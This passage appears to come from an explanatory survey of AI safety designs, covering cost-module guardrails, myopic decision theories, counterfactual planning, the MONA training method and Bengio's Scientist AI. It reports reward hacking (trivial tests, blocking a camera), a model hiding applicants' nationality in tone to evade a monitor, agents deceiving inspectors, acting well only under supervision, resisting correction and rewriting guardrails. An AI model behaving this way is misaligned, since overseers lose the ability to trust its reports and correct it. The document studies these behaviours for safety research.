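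The social terms are supposed to counteract this, so Byrnes tried to work out how to build them. People could watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame for whether the humans in it are happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network could learn to predict the ratings, and the designers could then freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. He found that both the frozen network and the critic would have to judge situations far from anything in the training data, the network when it scores them and the critic when it predicts those scores for plans nobody has tried.

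Byrnes argued that both problems are worse than ordinary errors on unfamiliar data because the planner searches for them. In one of his examples, an AI system that gets a good score from films of happy people starts to edit its own films. It discovers that certain textures produce an extraordinarily good score, although they show nobody being happy. This is the earlier calculation with a learned cost in place of a learned distance. Byrnes took human kindness as some evidence that the problem has a solution, but he objected that nobody knew what code to put in the module and that research on the rest of the design was going ahead anyway.

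Roman Leventov's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's design. This module records how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the cost of a plan. The normal balance depends on the situation. Saving energy may reasonably dominate when a robot opens a cupboard, but the robot's plan for a whole day should depend mainly on whether people will be content at the end of it. If self-interested terms dominate a plan at a level where they usually don't, or if the situation is entirely new, the controller makes the system plan again at a higher level or reconfigures the part that proposes actions.

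A controller that checks the balance between the cost terms is an improvement on simply adding them up. In the soup example, it could detect that a saving in time had outweighed the danger to a child and reject the plan, even though the plan had the lowest total cost. It helps less with the textures in the film. That plan has an excellent social score, so the balance between the terms looks normal and the controller would not intervene.

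For errors of that kind, Leventov suggested adding many components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan reflects good reasoning in some discipline, such as ethics, psychology or physics. A flawed plan would then pass only if every component misjudged it. As with adding a second predictor, the benefit depends on how far their errors coincide. He called the proposal much easier said than done, partly because people disagree about these disciplines. He also doubted whether a network could learn them by imitation.

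Byrnes replied in the comments that disagreement was not the main obstacle. Even if only one person's opinion mattered, he wrote, he would still have no idea what code corresponded to Leventov's description. Leventov responded with another post, about training such an agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. That would at least give the designers something to program, but the planner's safety would then depend on the outputs of a language model, and LeCun's design was meant to replace the fine-tuned behaviour of such models.

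Leventov did not present his modifications as a guarantee. He wrote that the Altruism Controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. If the robot can tamper with itself, he wrote, "all bets are off", because it could also alter the supposedly immutable cost module. He regarded that as a separate, unsolved problem. In LeCun's design, only protections outside the loop, or a guardrail that assigns a high cost to rewriting the guardrails, would stop the planner from choosing to rewrite them.

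## Decision rules that ignore certain effects

A guardrail term gives a planner a reason to avoid an action. Some designers instead leave the action available without penalty and change the decision rule so that the planner has nothing to gain from it.

### Cutting the links to other agents

Deceiving people usually helps an agent only if it changes what they do. Hubinger and Shimi (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, therefore propose an agent that never counts on changing what anyone does. This rules out more than deception, but they had no definition of deception precise enough to forbid it directly.

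LCDT, or "lonely CDT", is a variant of *causal decision theory* (CDT), which picks the action with the best expected consequences according to a causal model. The model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and labels on the nodes that represent agents' decisions. Just before choosing, an LCDT agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then treats those decisions as independent of what it does now.

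Suppose an agent runs a faulty pump and earns 10 points if the pump is still running tomorrow. An inspector reads the agent's report and decides whether to stop the pump. The inspector lets it run with probability 0.3 if the report mentions the fault and 0.9 if the report disguises it, but the agent loses 1 point for the effort of disguising it.

A CDT agent scores each report by the inspector's response to that report. An LCDT agent uses the same probability for both reports:

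P(run) = q · P(run | honest) + (1 − q) · P(run | disguised)

where q is a fixed guess at how likely the agent is to write an honest report. With q = 0.5, P(run) is 0.6.

| Report | Score under CDT | Score under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the fault | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Disguises the fault | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 |

The CDT agent disguises the fault and the LCDT agent reports it. The value of q doesn't affect the LCDT agent's choice, because it changes both LCDT scores by the same amount.

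Hubinger and Shimi also test the rule on a problem about behaving well only under supervision. In its smallest version, the agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment, where nobody is. If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and the overseer stops it. If it cooperates, it moves on to deployment, where it gets 4 points for defecting and none for cooperating. An agent that defects with probability p each time can expect p + 4p(1 − p) points. That is 1 point if it always defects, but 1.56 if it defects with probability 5/8, so the agent does better by sometimes cooperating in training. An LCDT agent ignores the overseer's response, so only the deployment payoff affects its choice, and it always defects. Hubinger and Shimi want this result because people will see the defection in training and can correct it.

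### What the cuts cost

Hubinger and Shimi admit that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, since it expects no response. It would also learn nothing useful from a human rater, because it would expect every action to get the same rating. They mainly want to use it for imitation, which doesn't require the agent to influence anyone. The agent predicts what a person would do and does the same. That person could be an idealised one who can consult simulated copies of himself.

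The rule also depends on which parts of the diagram are labeled as agents. If the model represents a person as many nerve cells, and no cell counts as an agent, the AI cuts nothing from the diagram and may deceive that person as readily as a CDT agent would.

In the comments, Joe Collman imagined an LCDT agent that can burn a kite while somebody is flying it. The agent has to predict the person's actions as if its own choice couldn't affect them, so after burning the kite it still expects the person to steer it left or right. Collman thought this made the agent's model of the world incoherent, and that the problem would be common because almost any real action changes what other people can do. Hubinger accepted the incoherence, but replied that it arises only at the moment of choice and that the agent can still learn from an accurate model.

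Another comment described how an agent could control the result of a decision without influencing the decision itself. If the agent expects someone to press button B, it can swap the wires so that B does what A used to do. The rule allows this because it doesn't cut the arrow from the agent to the wiring. Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could discover it.

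To imitate a complicated system efficiently, an LCDT agent may have to run a simulation with parts that count as agents. It would then ignore its influence on its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern.

### Planning in a deliberately inaccurate world

Koen Holtman, another commenter, saw that LCDT was related to a method he had published earlier that year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates the world in which an agent acts from the *planning world* in which it works out what to do. The designers create the planning world by editing a reasonably accurate model. The agent finds the best action in the edited model and then carries out that action in the real world. In LCDT, the edit cuts the arrows into other agents' decisions. In Holtman's description of the kite example, the person in the planning world keeps making the right gestures with a rope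 that has no kite on it. The agent can still compute a score for that future, but the score may be a poor guide to action.

His main example is an agent with an input terminal, through which its owners can send it a better reward function. The agent now earns one point for each paperclip. It can either make 10 paperclips or use its arms to type in a new function that gives 10^10000 points per step. In an accurate planning world, typing scores far higher. Even if people would stop the agent 99 times out of 100, typing would still have a higher expected score than making as many paperclips as it could.

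Holtman edits the planning world so that the current reward function scores every future step, whatever input arrives through the terminal. With this change, the agent earns nothing in the current step by typing into the terminal, and typing doesn't affect any later score, so it makes the paperclips instead. It also has no direct reason to stop its owners from using the terminal.

He calls an agent *indifferent* to a node X in the planning world if its expected utility stays the same whatever probabilities replace X. Anyone can check for this on the diagram, because the agent is indifferent to X if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to X but none leads from X to a reward.

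The agent in the example is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could still use the terminal's metal to make paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal nearby. His emergency stop button has a similar weakness. The button has no effect in the planning world, so the agent gains nothing directly by guarding it. But the agent might threaten people to make them produce paperclips, and its model of those people may predict that threats work better if they can't reach the button, which would give it an indirect reason to block access. It might also build a second machine without a stop button, since it would gain nothing by adding one. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce such risks to zero, and he recommends several independent safety mechanisms.

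### Which agents keep their goals

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove any of these rules. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when an ideal agent would change its goals in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At every step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function (or the whole policy) it will use from the next step on. They compare three ways of valuing the future, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic.

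One of their examples is a chess program. A bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that good play earns an average of 0.6 per move, that the program would play carelessly after the change and earn 0.1 by the old measure, and that each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The weights add up to 10, which gives these values:

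| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its later moves from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, because a function that always returns 1 gives the highest possible value whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent ignores that the change will affect its play, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would play badly after the change and judges that play by its current goal. The current move would still earn 0.6, but all later moves together would add only 0.9, so it keeps its goal.

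The theorem about realistic agents assumes that:

- the agent starts with a policy that is exactly optimal by the realistic measure;
- it knows what every possible modification would do;
- a modification affects neither the utility function's verdict on a given course of events nor the agent's forecast of how the world will respond to a given action;
- the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero.

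Every later policy the agent adopts therefore also acts optimally by the *original* utility function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would make a worse choice than the old one after some observation. That observation has a positive probability, and the new policy does no better after any other observation, so its expected value is strictly lower and an optimal agent would not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

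*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only if they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself however it breaks ties. Their result covers only the course of events that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might act badly in situations that the agent should never reach. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it shows wins.

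LeCun's planner could have the same protection against rewriting its guardrail terms. It would need to score predicted states with its current guardrails and correctly predict what it would do without them. It would also need to plan far enough ahead for its predictions to include the resulting harm.

Preserving goals is good only if the goals are good. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent with a faulty utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It may also switch off its own learning or exploration if these lower its expected utility. Holtman's terminal agent accepts new goals because it evaluates the future as the ignorant agent does, scoring later steps with its present reward function and planning as if it would keep pursuing that function. This ignorance also leaves the terminal agent willing to turn its terminal into paperclips, just as it lets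 the ignorant agent damage itself by accident.

### Training without credit for later rewards

LCDT and counterfactual planning need an explicit causal diagram to edit, which most trained networks don't have. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) puts the restriction into training instead. It targets multi-step *reward hacking*, where a system takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way that its designers would not want.

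Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the choice at step t to increase

r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

where r is the reward and γ a discount for later rewards. An early action therefore gets credit for anything it makes possible later, including a hack. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) increases only

r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only from an overseer's forecasts, so it gets no credit for a long strategy whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee.

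Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about *control incentives* in the corresponding causal diagrams. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to something it tries to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through all later states and rewards, but with MONA they run only through the immediate state, reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

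### Three tasks with a hack built in

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

In a coding task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program that had to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the system with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The system trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the proper tests.

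In this task, the reward for writing tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose trivial and thorough tests are both fully correct, and the program passes all the trivial tests but only 70 per cent of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the total reward is 1.1 with trivial tests and 0.8 with thorough ones (without discounting), so the system has an incentive to write trivial tests. MONA removes this incentive by training the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 in both cases. That reward doesn't favour thorough tests either, so if the system writes them, it probably learned to do so before this training.

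In a loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances did so 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced a higher score, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

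The third task was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for both. The agent didn't use this trick under MONA, but it did with a longer planning horizon. Moderate errors in the approval did little harm if the researchers chose a suitable horizon.

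These results support the theorem's main prediction, but two of the three tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three to allow a hack. A fourth task, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because the agents never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent, even under ordinary training.

In another experiment on the loan task, the team replaced the overseer's forecast with a measured result. A frozen model made the decision from the summary, and its score served as the approval. The protection failed, and the hidden nationality came back. To keep the protection, approval has to depend on whether a step *looks* useful to the overseer. Expert forecasters can cause the same failure. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without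 knowing about it.

This restriction can also exclude good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks people can usually still detect and correct.

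### From the theorem to the trained network

The theorems describe agents that choose perfectly according to a given diagram or value function. A trained network only approximates such a rule, and only on data similar to what it has seen. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA doesn't guarantee the absence of multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimisation. A step that looks good by itself may happen to set up a hack, which the system can then exploit one step at a time. The network may also keep habits or goals from earlier training, or carry out learned planning that the single-step reward doesn't require.

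One example of such habits comes from the loan task. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still did not mention nationality in the summary and hid it in the tone instead. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

Shared weights may also let the second step affect the first, even if no credit passes back. In the coding task, one network writes both the tests and the program, so rewards for the program change weights that the network also uses to write tests. Hubinger and Shimi likewise cite work by Krueger and colleagues, who found that rewarding only immediate results doesn't fully remove incentives to influence later ones.

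In one grid experiment, the team started training with an agent that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit. This is the best reply to these doubts, because it suggests that MONA does more than preserve good behaviour that was already there. In an early version of the coding task, the model so rarely tried a hack that both methods produced safe behaviour, so comparing them would not have shown whether MONA helped. The loan experiment also shows how to check a trained network without relying on the theorem. If changing an applicant's nationality changes the decision, the network is using nationality, whatever its incentives were.

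### No reason to do it, but still able to

If a decision rule ignores an effect, that effect makes no difference to an action's score, so anything else that changes the score, however slightly, can decide whether the effect happens. An action mask gives a stronger guarantee because it makes it impossible for the system to issue a blocked command, as long as the code works.

In the pump example, the LCDT agent was honest because disguising the fault took extra effort. If mentioning the fault takes the extra effort instead, the honest report scores 6 − 1 = 5 and the misleading one scores 6. The agent then leaves the fault out to save one point of effort, which misleads the inspector. Collman made the more general objection that an LCDT agent would accept an arbitrarily bad effect on other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes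 that its future self will act the same either way.

Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, not one that is safe in every other respect. He argued that if the agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where the developers can correct it. This is a good answer for harms that appear in training, but it doesn't help with harms that arise only in circumstances the developers never tried. A careless agent can cause those harms without hiding anything.

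A narrower rule might avoid some of these drawbacks. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, 2023) gives the formal definition of deception that Hubinger and Shimi lacked. It also gives criteria for finding deception in a causal diagram and reports experiments that use these results to reduce deception in trained agents and language models. With such a definition, designers could write a rule against deception that still lets an agent ask someone to open a door.

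### Excluded strategies built from permitted steps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that designers can remove deception from a system's thinking. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he argues that if deceiving people would advance a system's objective, that is a fact about the world and not about the system, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting useful facts. Training may teach the system to avoid recognisably deceptive thoughts, but the system can combine other, harmless-looking methods into a plan with the same effect.

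The pump agent could do this in a few steps. It collects old reports and notes how long each pump kept running afterwards. It puts the results in a table and searches for the report layout associated with the longest running times. That layout puts faults in an appendix on page 40, and the agent adopts it. The agent doesn't think about the inspector's beliefs at any step. An LCDT agent could arrive at the same plan if its model treated running time as a property of the layout, because the diagram would then contain no decision by the inspector to cut off.

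This is a serious objection to a reasoning exclusion, and to any rule that depends on recognising deceptive thoughts or labelling people correctly. It is weaker against MONA, which doesn't need to recognise deceptive thoughts. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends malicious code past a scanner. Ordinary training against the scanner can teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks that step is useful, even if the overseer has never considered this trick. Soares's argument assumes that deception advances the system's objective, and MONA is designed to make that false for plans of several steps.

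It remains true for a single step that fools the overseer. In the coding task, for example, a program can store the expected answer to each test, which takes no preparation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and it can't do unacceptable harm. MONA can't enforce the limit on harm by itself, since it changes only what training rewards. A filter that blocks the most dangerous commands could enforce part of that limit.

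## Systems that predict and do not choose

Yoshua Bengio proposes to leave out the step that selects an action. His *Scientist AI* would estimate probabilities, including those of an action's results, and leave decisions to people or to separate code that they can inspect. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is trying to build the system. Unlike Karnofsky's program, which picked the action with the highest score and reported it instead of taking it, the Scientist AI's predictor would not score outcomes.

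### Theories and probabilities

The 2025 design has two parts. A generator proposes theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over the theories.

Suppose several people in a village fall ill, and most of them drank from the same well. The generator proposes two theories. Bayes' rule gives each theory a probability proportional to its prior (how plausible it was beforehand) times the probability of the data if the theory is true.

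| Theory | Prior | Probability of the data | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The well is contaminated | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Food from the market is contaminated | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Someone then asks whether closing the well would end the outbreak. If the probability that it would is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, the answer should be 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72. The prior and the data determine this answer, so the inference machine has nothing to choose. With a realistic number of theories, nobody can compute the sum exactly, so a neural network has to learn to approximate it.

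The data also need preparation, because a language model learns to continue texts as their writers would, and writers have aims and sometimes lie. LawZero therefore wants to record "the mayor said that the well is safe" instead of "the well is safe". The safety of the well is then a separate, unobserved variable, and the mayor's wish to avoid a panic may explain the statement just as well. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat these claims, while the Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make them.

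The design doesn't exclude reasoning about deception, because the network has to work out deceptions to predict what liars will say. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He claims only that the system doesn't choose its own answers for their effects.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that nobody can infer the correct causal model from observations without either causal assumptions or actions. In the village, for example, a fever may make people thirsty and send them to the well. The objection is sound for purely passive data, but the Scientist AI could also learn from records of people's experiments. Its causal inferences would be less reliable for anything that people have never tried.

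### Why no goal should arise

Bengio and his colleagues think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the ways to act, and remove the goals. By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes the two. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has none. The classifier would acquire a goal if its designers counted errors on one class twice as heavily as other errors.

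Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the network has no goal at the start of training and would have none if it reached the training target. It starts with random weights, which are very unlikely to produce the many coordinated choices needed to pursue a goal. The target is a set of probabilities that depend only on the prior and the data.

Under *consequence invariance*, training must not reward, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rule applies to developers as well as code, so a company would break it by trying several versions and keeping the one whose answers led to the best outcomes. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but later observations of those effects can be used only as data for a later training run. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't store a plan.

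In a public exchange in February 2026, LeCun objected that useful systems need objectives, and Bengio answered that he opposes hidden goals, not all goals. Bengio's design has objectives, since training minimises a loss and the code around the predictor may pursue a goal that people have written down and can audit. LeCun's planner also has a separate predictor and explicit cost terms, so on paper the two designs are closer than the exchange suggests. But LeCun wants the system to try uncertain actions and correct its predictor when the results differ from the forecast. Bengio's rule forbids such feedback within a training run, because training a predictor to be accurate about the effects of its own outputs would favour outputs that make those effects easier to predict.

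A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought that measures of this kind probably make a system less agentic, but that the 2025 paper distinguished too sharply between agents and non-agents. The commenter also expected basically all of the measures to fail at superhuman capability.

### The safety theorem of 2026

LawZero has since tried to replace some of these arguments with mathematics. In July 2026, it announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present the safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

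Their system surrounds the predictor with a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, ordinary code queries the predictor for how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have named, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the code withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers as a whole would still raise the odds of that harm above a second limit, according to the ideal probabilities.

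The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

Both R and C depend on dividing all possible predictors into groups with nearly equal training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. Training can multiply the share in any group by at most C. After training, the share in every group is therefore at most C · R, and so is the share over all groups. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

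Nobody knows R or C, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident.

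The safety case also depends on conditions outside the inequality:

- The ideal probabilities, combined with the guardrail, must themselves be safe over the whole deployment.
- Nobody may have rigged the prior or the data.
- The designers must have named the right harm.

The condition about the whole deployment is demanding because small increases in risk can accumulate over many answers. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a harm (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the harm's probability) by 0.1, which is below the guardrail's threshold. If the effects add up, fifty such answers raise the probability from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leave the details to future work. They exclude deliberate misuse, hostile queries and systems of several interacting predictors.

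### Errors with a common cause

The figure of 10^−20,000 depends on the mistakes being independent, but errors in a neural network often share a cause. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a network underestimates harm whenever a reply sounds warm and supportive, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a hundred has such a flaw, the share of predictors that are dangerous is about one in a hundred.

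Such a network needs no goal, though it still meets the definition of a dangerous predictor. The theorem would therefore remain true, but R would be too large for the theorem to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues accept in an appendix that their estimate can collapse if the training loss hardly penalises harmful errors. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

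A network can also miss a theory. The 2025 paper compares training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where a mountain's height represents a theory's probability. An explorer who doesn't visit every spot may miss a mountain. If the generator in the village example never proposes that the well is contaminated, the market theory gets all the probability. The answer about closing the well then drops from 72 per cent to 10 per cent, with no sign that a theory is missing.

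Bengio suggests giving the system every theory people have already proposed, estimating the network's error and tightening the guardrail's threshold accordingly, and using more computing power. These should help with small errors, but an error estimate from the same network is less useful against a theory the network has never considered. More computing power brings the network's answers closer to the ideal probabilities for the available data, but those probabilities can be wrong if the data contain no evidence of a hazard.

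A planner that searches for actions the predictor rates highly will tend to find ones the predictor has overrated, as with the robot arm and the hand. Bengio and colleagues also warn in the 2025 paper that an overconfident model lets a search discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They expect averaging over many theories to make this less common.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

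Even a system that predicts probabilities perfectly may still have to choose which forecast to publish, because publishing a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose savers leave their money in a bank if the published probability of its failure is below 50 per cent, and otherwise rush to withdraw it. If the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing when they stay and a 95 per cent chance when they withdraw, either figure would be accurate once published.

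| Published probability of failure | What savers do | Actual probability of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stay | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 40% | Stay | 5% | 0.17 |
| 95% | Run | 95% | 0.0475 |

A forecast q confirms itself if

q = P(failure, if the system publishes q)

Predictions of 5 per cent and 95 per cent are equally accurate here, so a system that optimises only for accuracy has no basis for favouring the one that saves the bank.

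With slightly different numbers, the forecast that causes a bank run is the more accurate one. If the bank fails with probability 0.10 when savers stay and 0.98 when they run, a forecast of 10 per cent has an expected error of 0.09 and a forecast of 98 per cent has an expected error of 0.02. Training that rewarded accuracy measured after publication would teach the system to make forecasts that cause bank runs.

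Consequence invariance forbids that kind of training, but someone still has to decide which forecast to publish. LawZero proposes asking the predictor only conditional questions. "How likely is failure if we publish 5 per cent?" has one correct answer, and so does the same question about 95 per cent. Ordinary code then picks between the consistent forecasts by a written rule, such as choosing the one with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast about the future, regardless of consequences. If that means the less confident forecast, the rule doesn't settle the choice between 5 and 95 per cent, which are equally confident.

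The 2025 paper also proposes asking for a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. The predicted outcome then doesn't depend on the forecast, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it. For example, a weaker bank might have a 60 per cent chance of failing if no forecast were published, but publishing that figure would start a run and raise the chance to 95 per cent.

The complete system still makes a choice, but in readable code rather than in the network. This is an improvement if the network answers the conditional questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The training data may include few cases in which the predictor's own forecasts affected anything, so Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations of this kind and adding the results to the data.

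Their 2026 paper also gives a small example of how a predictor could steer events over time. A counter moves up or down by one at each step, and it moves up with the probability that the system publishes, as long as that lies between 25 and 75 per cent. A predictor that publishes 75 per cent whenever the counter is below 10, and 25 per cent whenever it is above, will keep it near 10 while making only correct forecasts.

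A formal version of consequence invariance excludes this predictor. Up and down are mirror images in the example, so the condition requires the forecast of "up" at 5 to equal the forecast of "down" at −5. The steering predictor gives 75 per cent for the first and 25 per cent for the second. But a predictor that steers the counter towards zero passes, because its forecasts have the required symmetry. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they do not analyse. A bank's failure and its survival aren't mirror images, so it is unclear how much the condition would exclude in that case.

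### A short program makes an agent

A user can also put the choice back on purpose, with an outer loop like the one Tallinn described to Karnofsky:

```
1  repeat:
2      situation = observe()
3      for each action in action_list:
4          chance[action] = predict(goal, if_we_do=action, given=situation)
5      carry_out(the action with the highest chance)
```

Line 4 calls the predictor, which has not changed. Suppose a builder runs this program to get a planning permit. The predictor estimates that his probability of getting it is 0.6 if he submits the true land survey and 0.8 if he submits a forged one, so line 5 submits the forgery. The program deceives the planning office, even though none of its components gave the builder false information.

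Bengio and colleagues described this kind of conversion in 2025. In their version, a program repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then does it. They note that a user could build such a system by accident. Their main defence is to use the predictor as a guardrail for the agent. Before line 5 runs, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the code would block the forgery if the designers had listed fraud among the harms. Fornasiere and colleagues would also restrict access and refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make a drug.

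That last restriction would stop the 2025 version of the loop but not the five lines above, which query only the consequences of actions and not what an agent would do. The guardrail needs answers to the same kind of query. Anyone who controls the code and the weights can also leave the guardrail out. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and they also call for laws and international treaties.

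*AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a more limited role. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, for instance, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls provide further checks. Safety therefore doesn't rest entirely on the predictor's honesty, but the system contains an agent from the start.

### Why advisers become agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep turning systems that predict into systems that choose because they benefit from doing so. One benefit is speed. If half the time spent on each decision goes to getting a person's approval, even an infinitely fast adviser can only double the pace. The person may also stop improving the results. Branwen writes that in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, the human players helped at first, but from about 2007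 their mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that agents will be better at prediction. A system that can act can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Since it can also refrain from acting, it should do at least as well as a system that only gives advice, if it has enough data to learn when actions don't help. The Scientist AI lacks this advantage by design. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. People can still run an experiment to test the theories and add the result to the data, but they may be slower than an agent.

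Developments up to late 2026 support the economic argument. The first widely used chatbots only returned text, but developers now routinely put language models in loops that run tools, and even Google Maps now does more than give advice. Many of these systems still ask a person to approve some actions, but few developers have limited their systems to advice when they could offer to do the task.

The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models gained much of their general ability by predicting a fixed collection of text they did not choose, and developers added training by reward afterwards. This suggests that a pure predictor can become very capable. But GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Until then, Branwen had considered the possibility of dangerous planning arising inside a tool mostly theoretical. Bengio's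 relabelling of the data is meant to prevent models from imitating agents in this way.

Bengio has partly accepted the demand for agents. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, writes that the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI had been that "the world wants agents", and that Bengio now believes he can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its guarantees. In the interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that the same kind of mathematics can be used to construct and train the agent. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, so it does not settle the first doubt, and the paper leaves safety cases for agents built on the predictor to future work.

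## Planning that a network learns without being given a planner

Bengio's design removes the selection step from the code, but the network may still contain one. Every design so far gives its networks a job, such as predicting the next state or estimating a probability. The job determines what a network receives, what it returns and how training scores it, but not how the network gets from the input to the output. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, states, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

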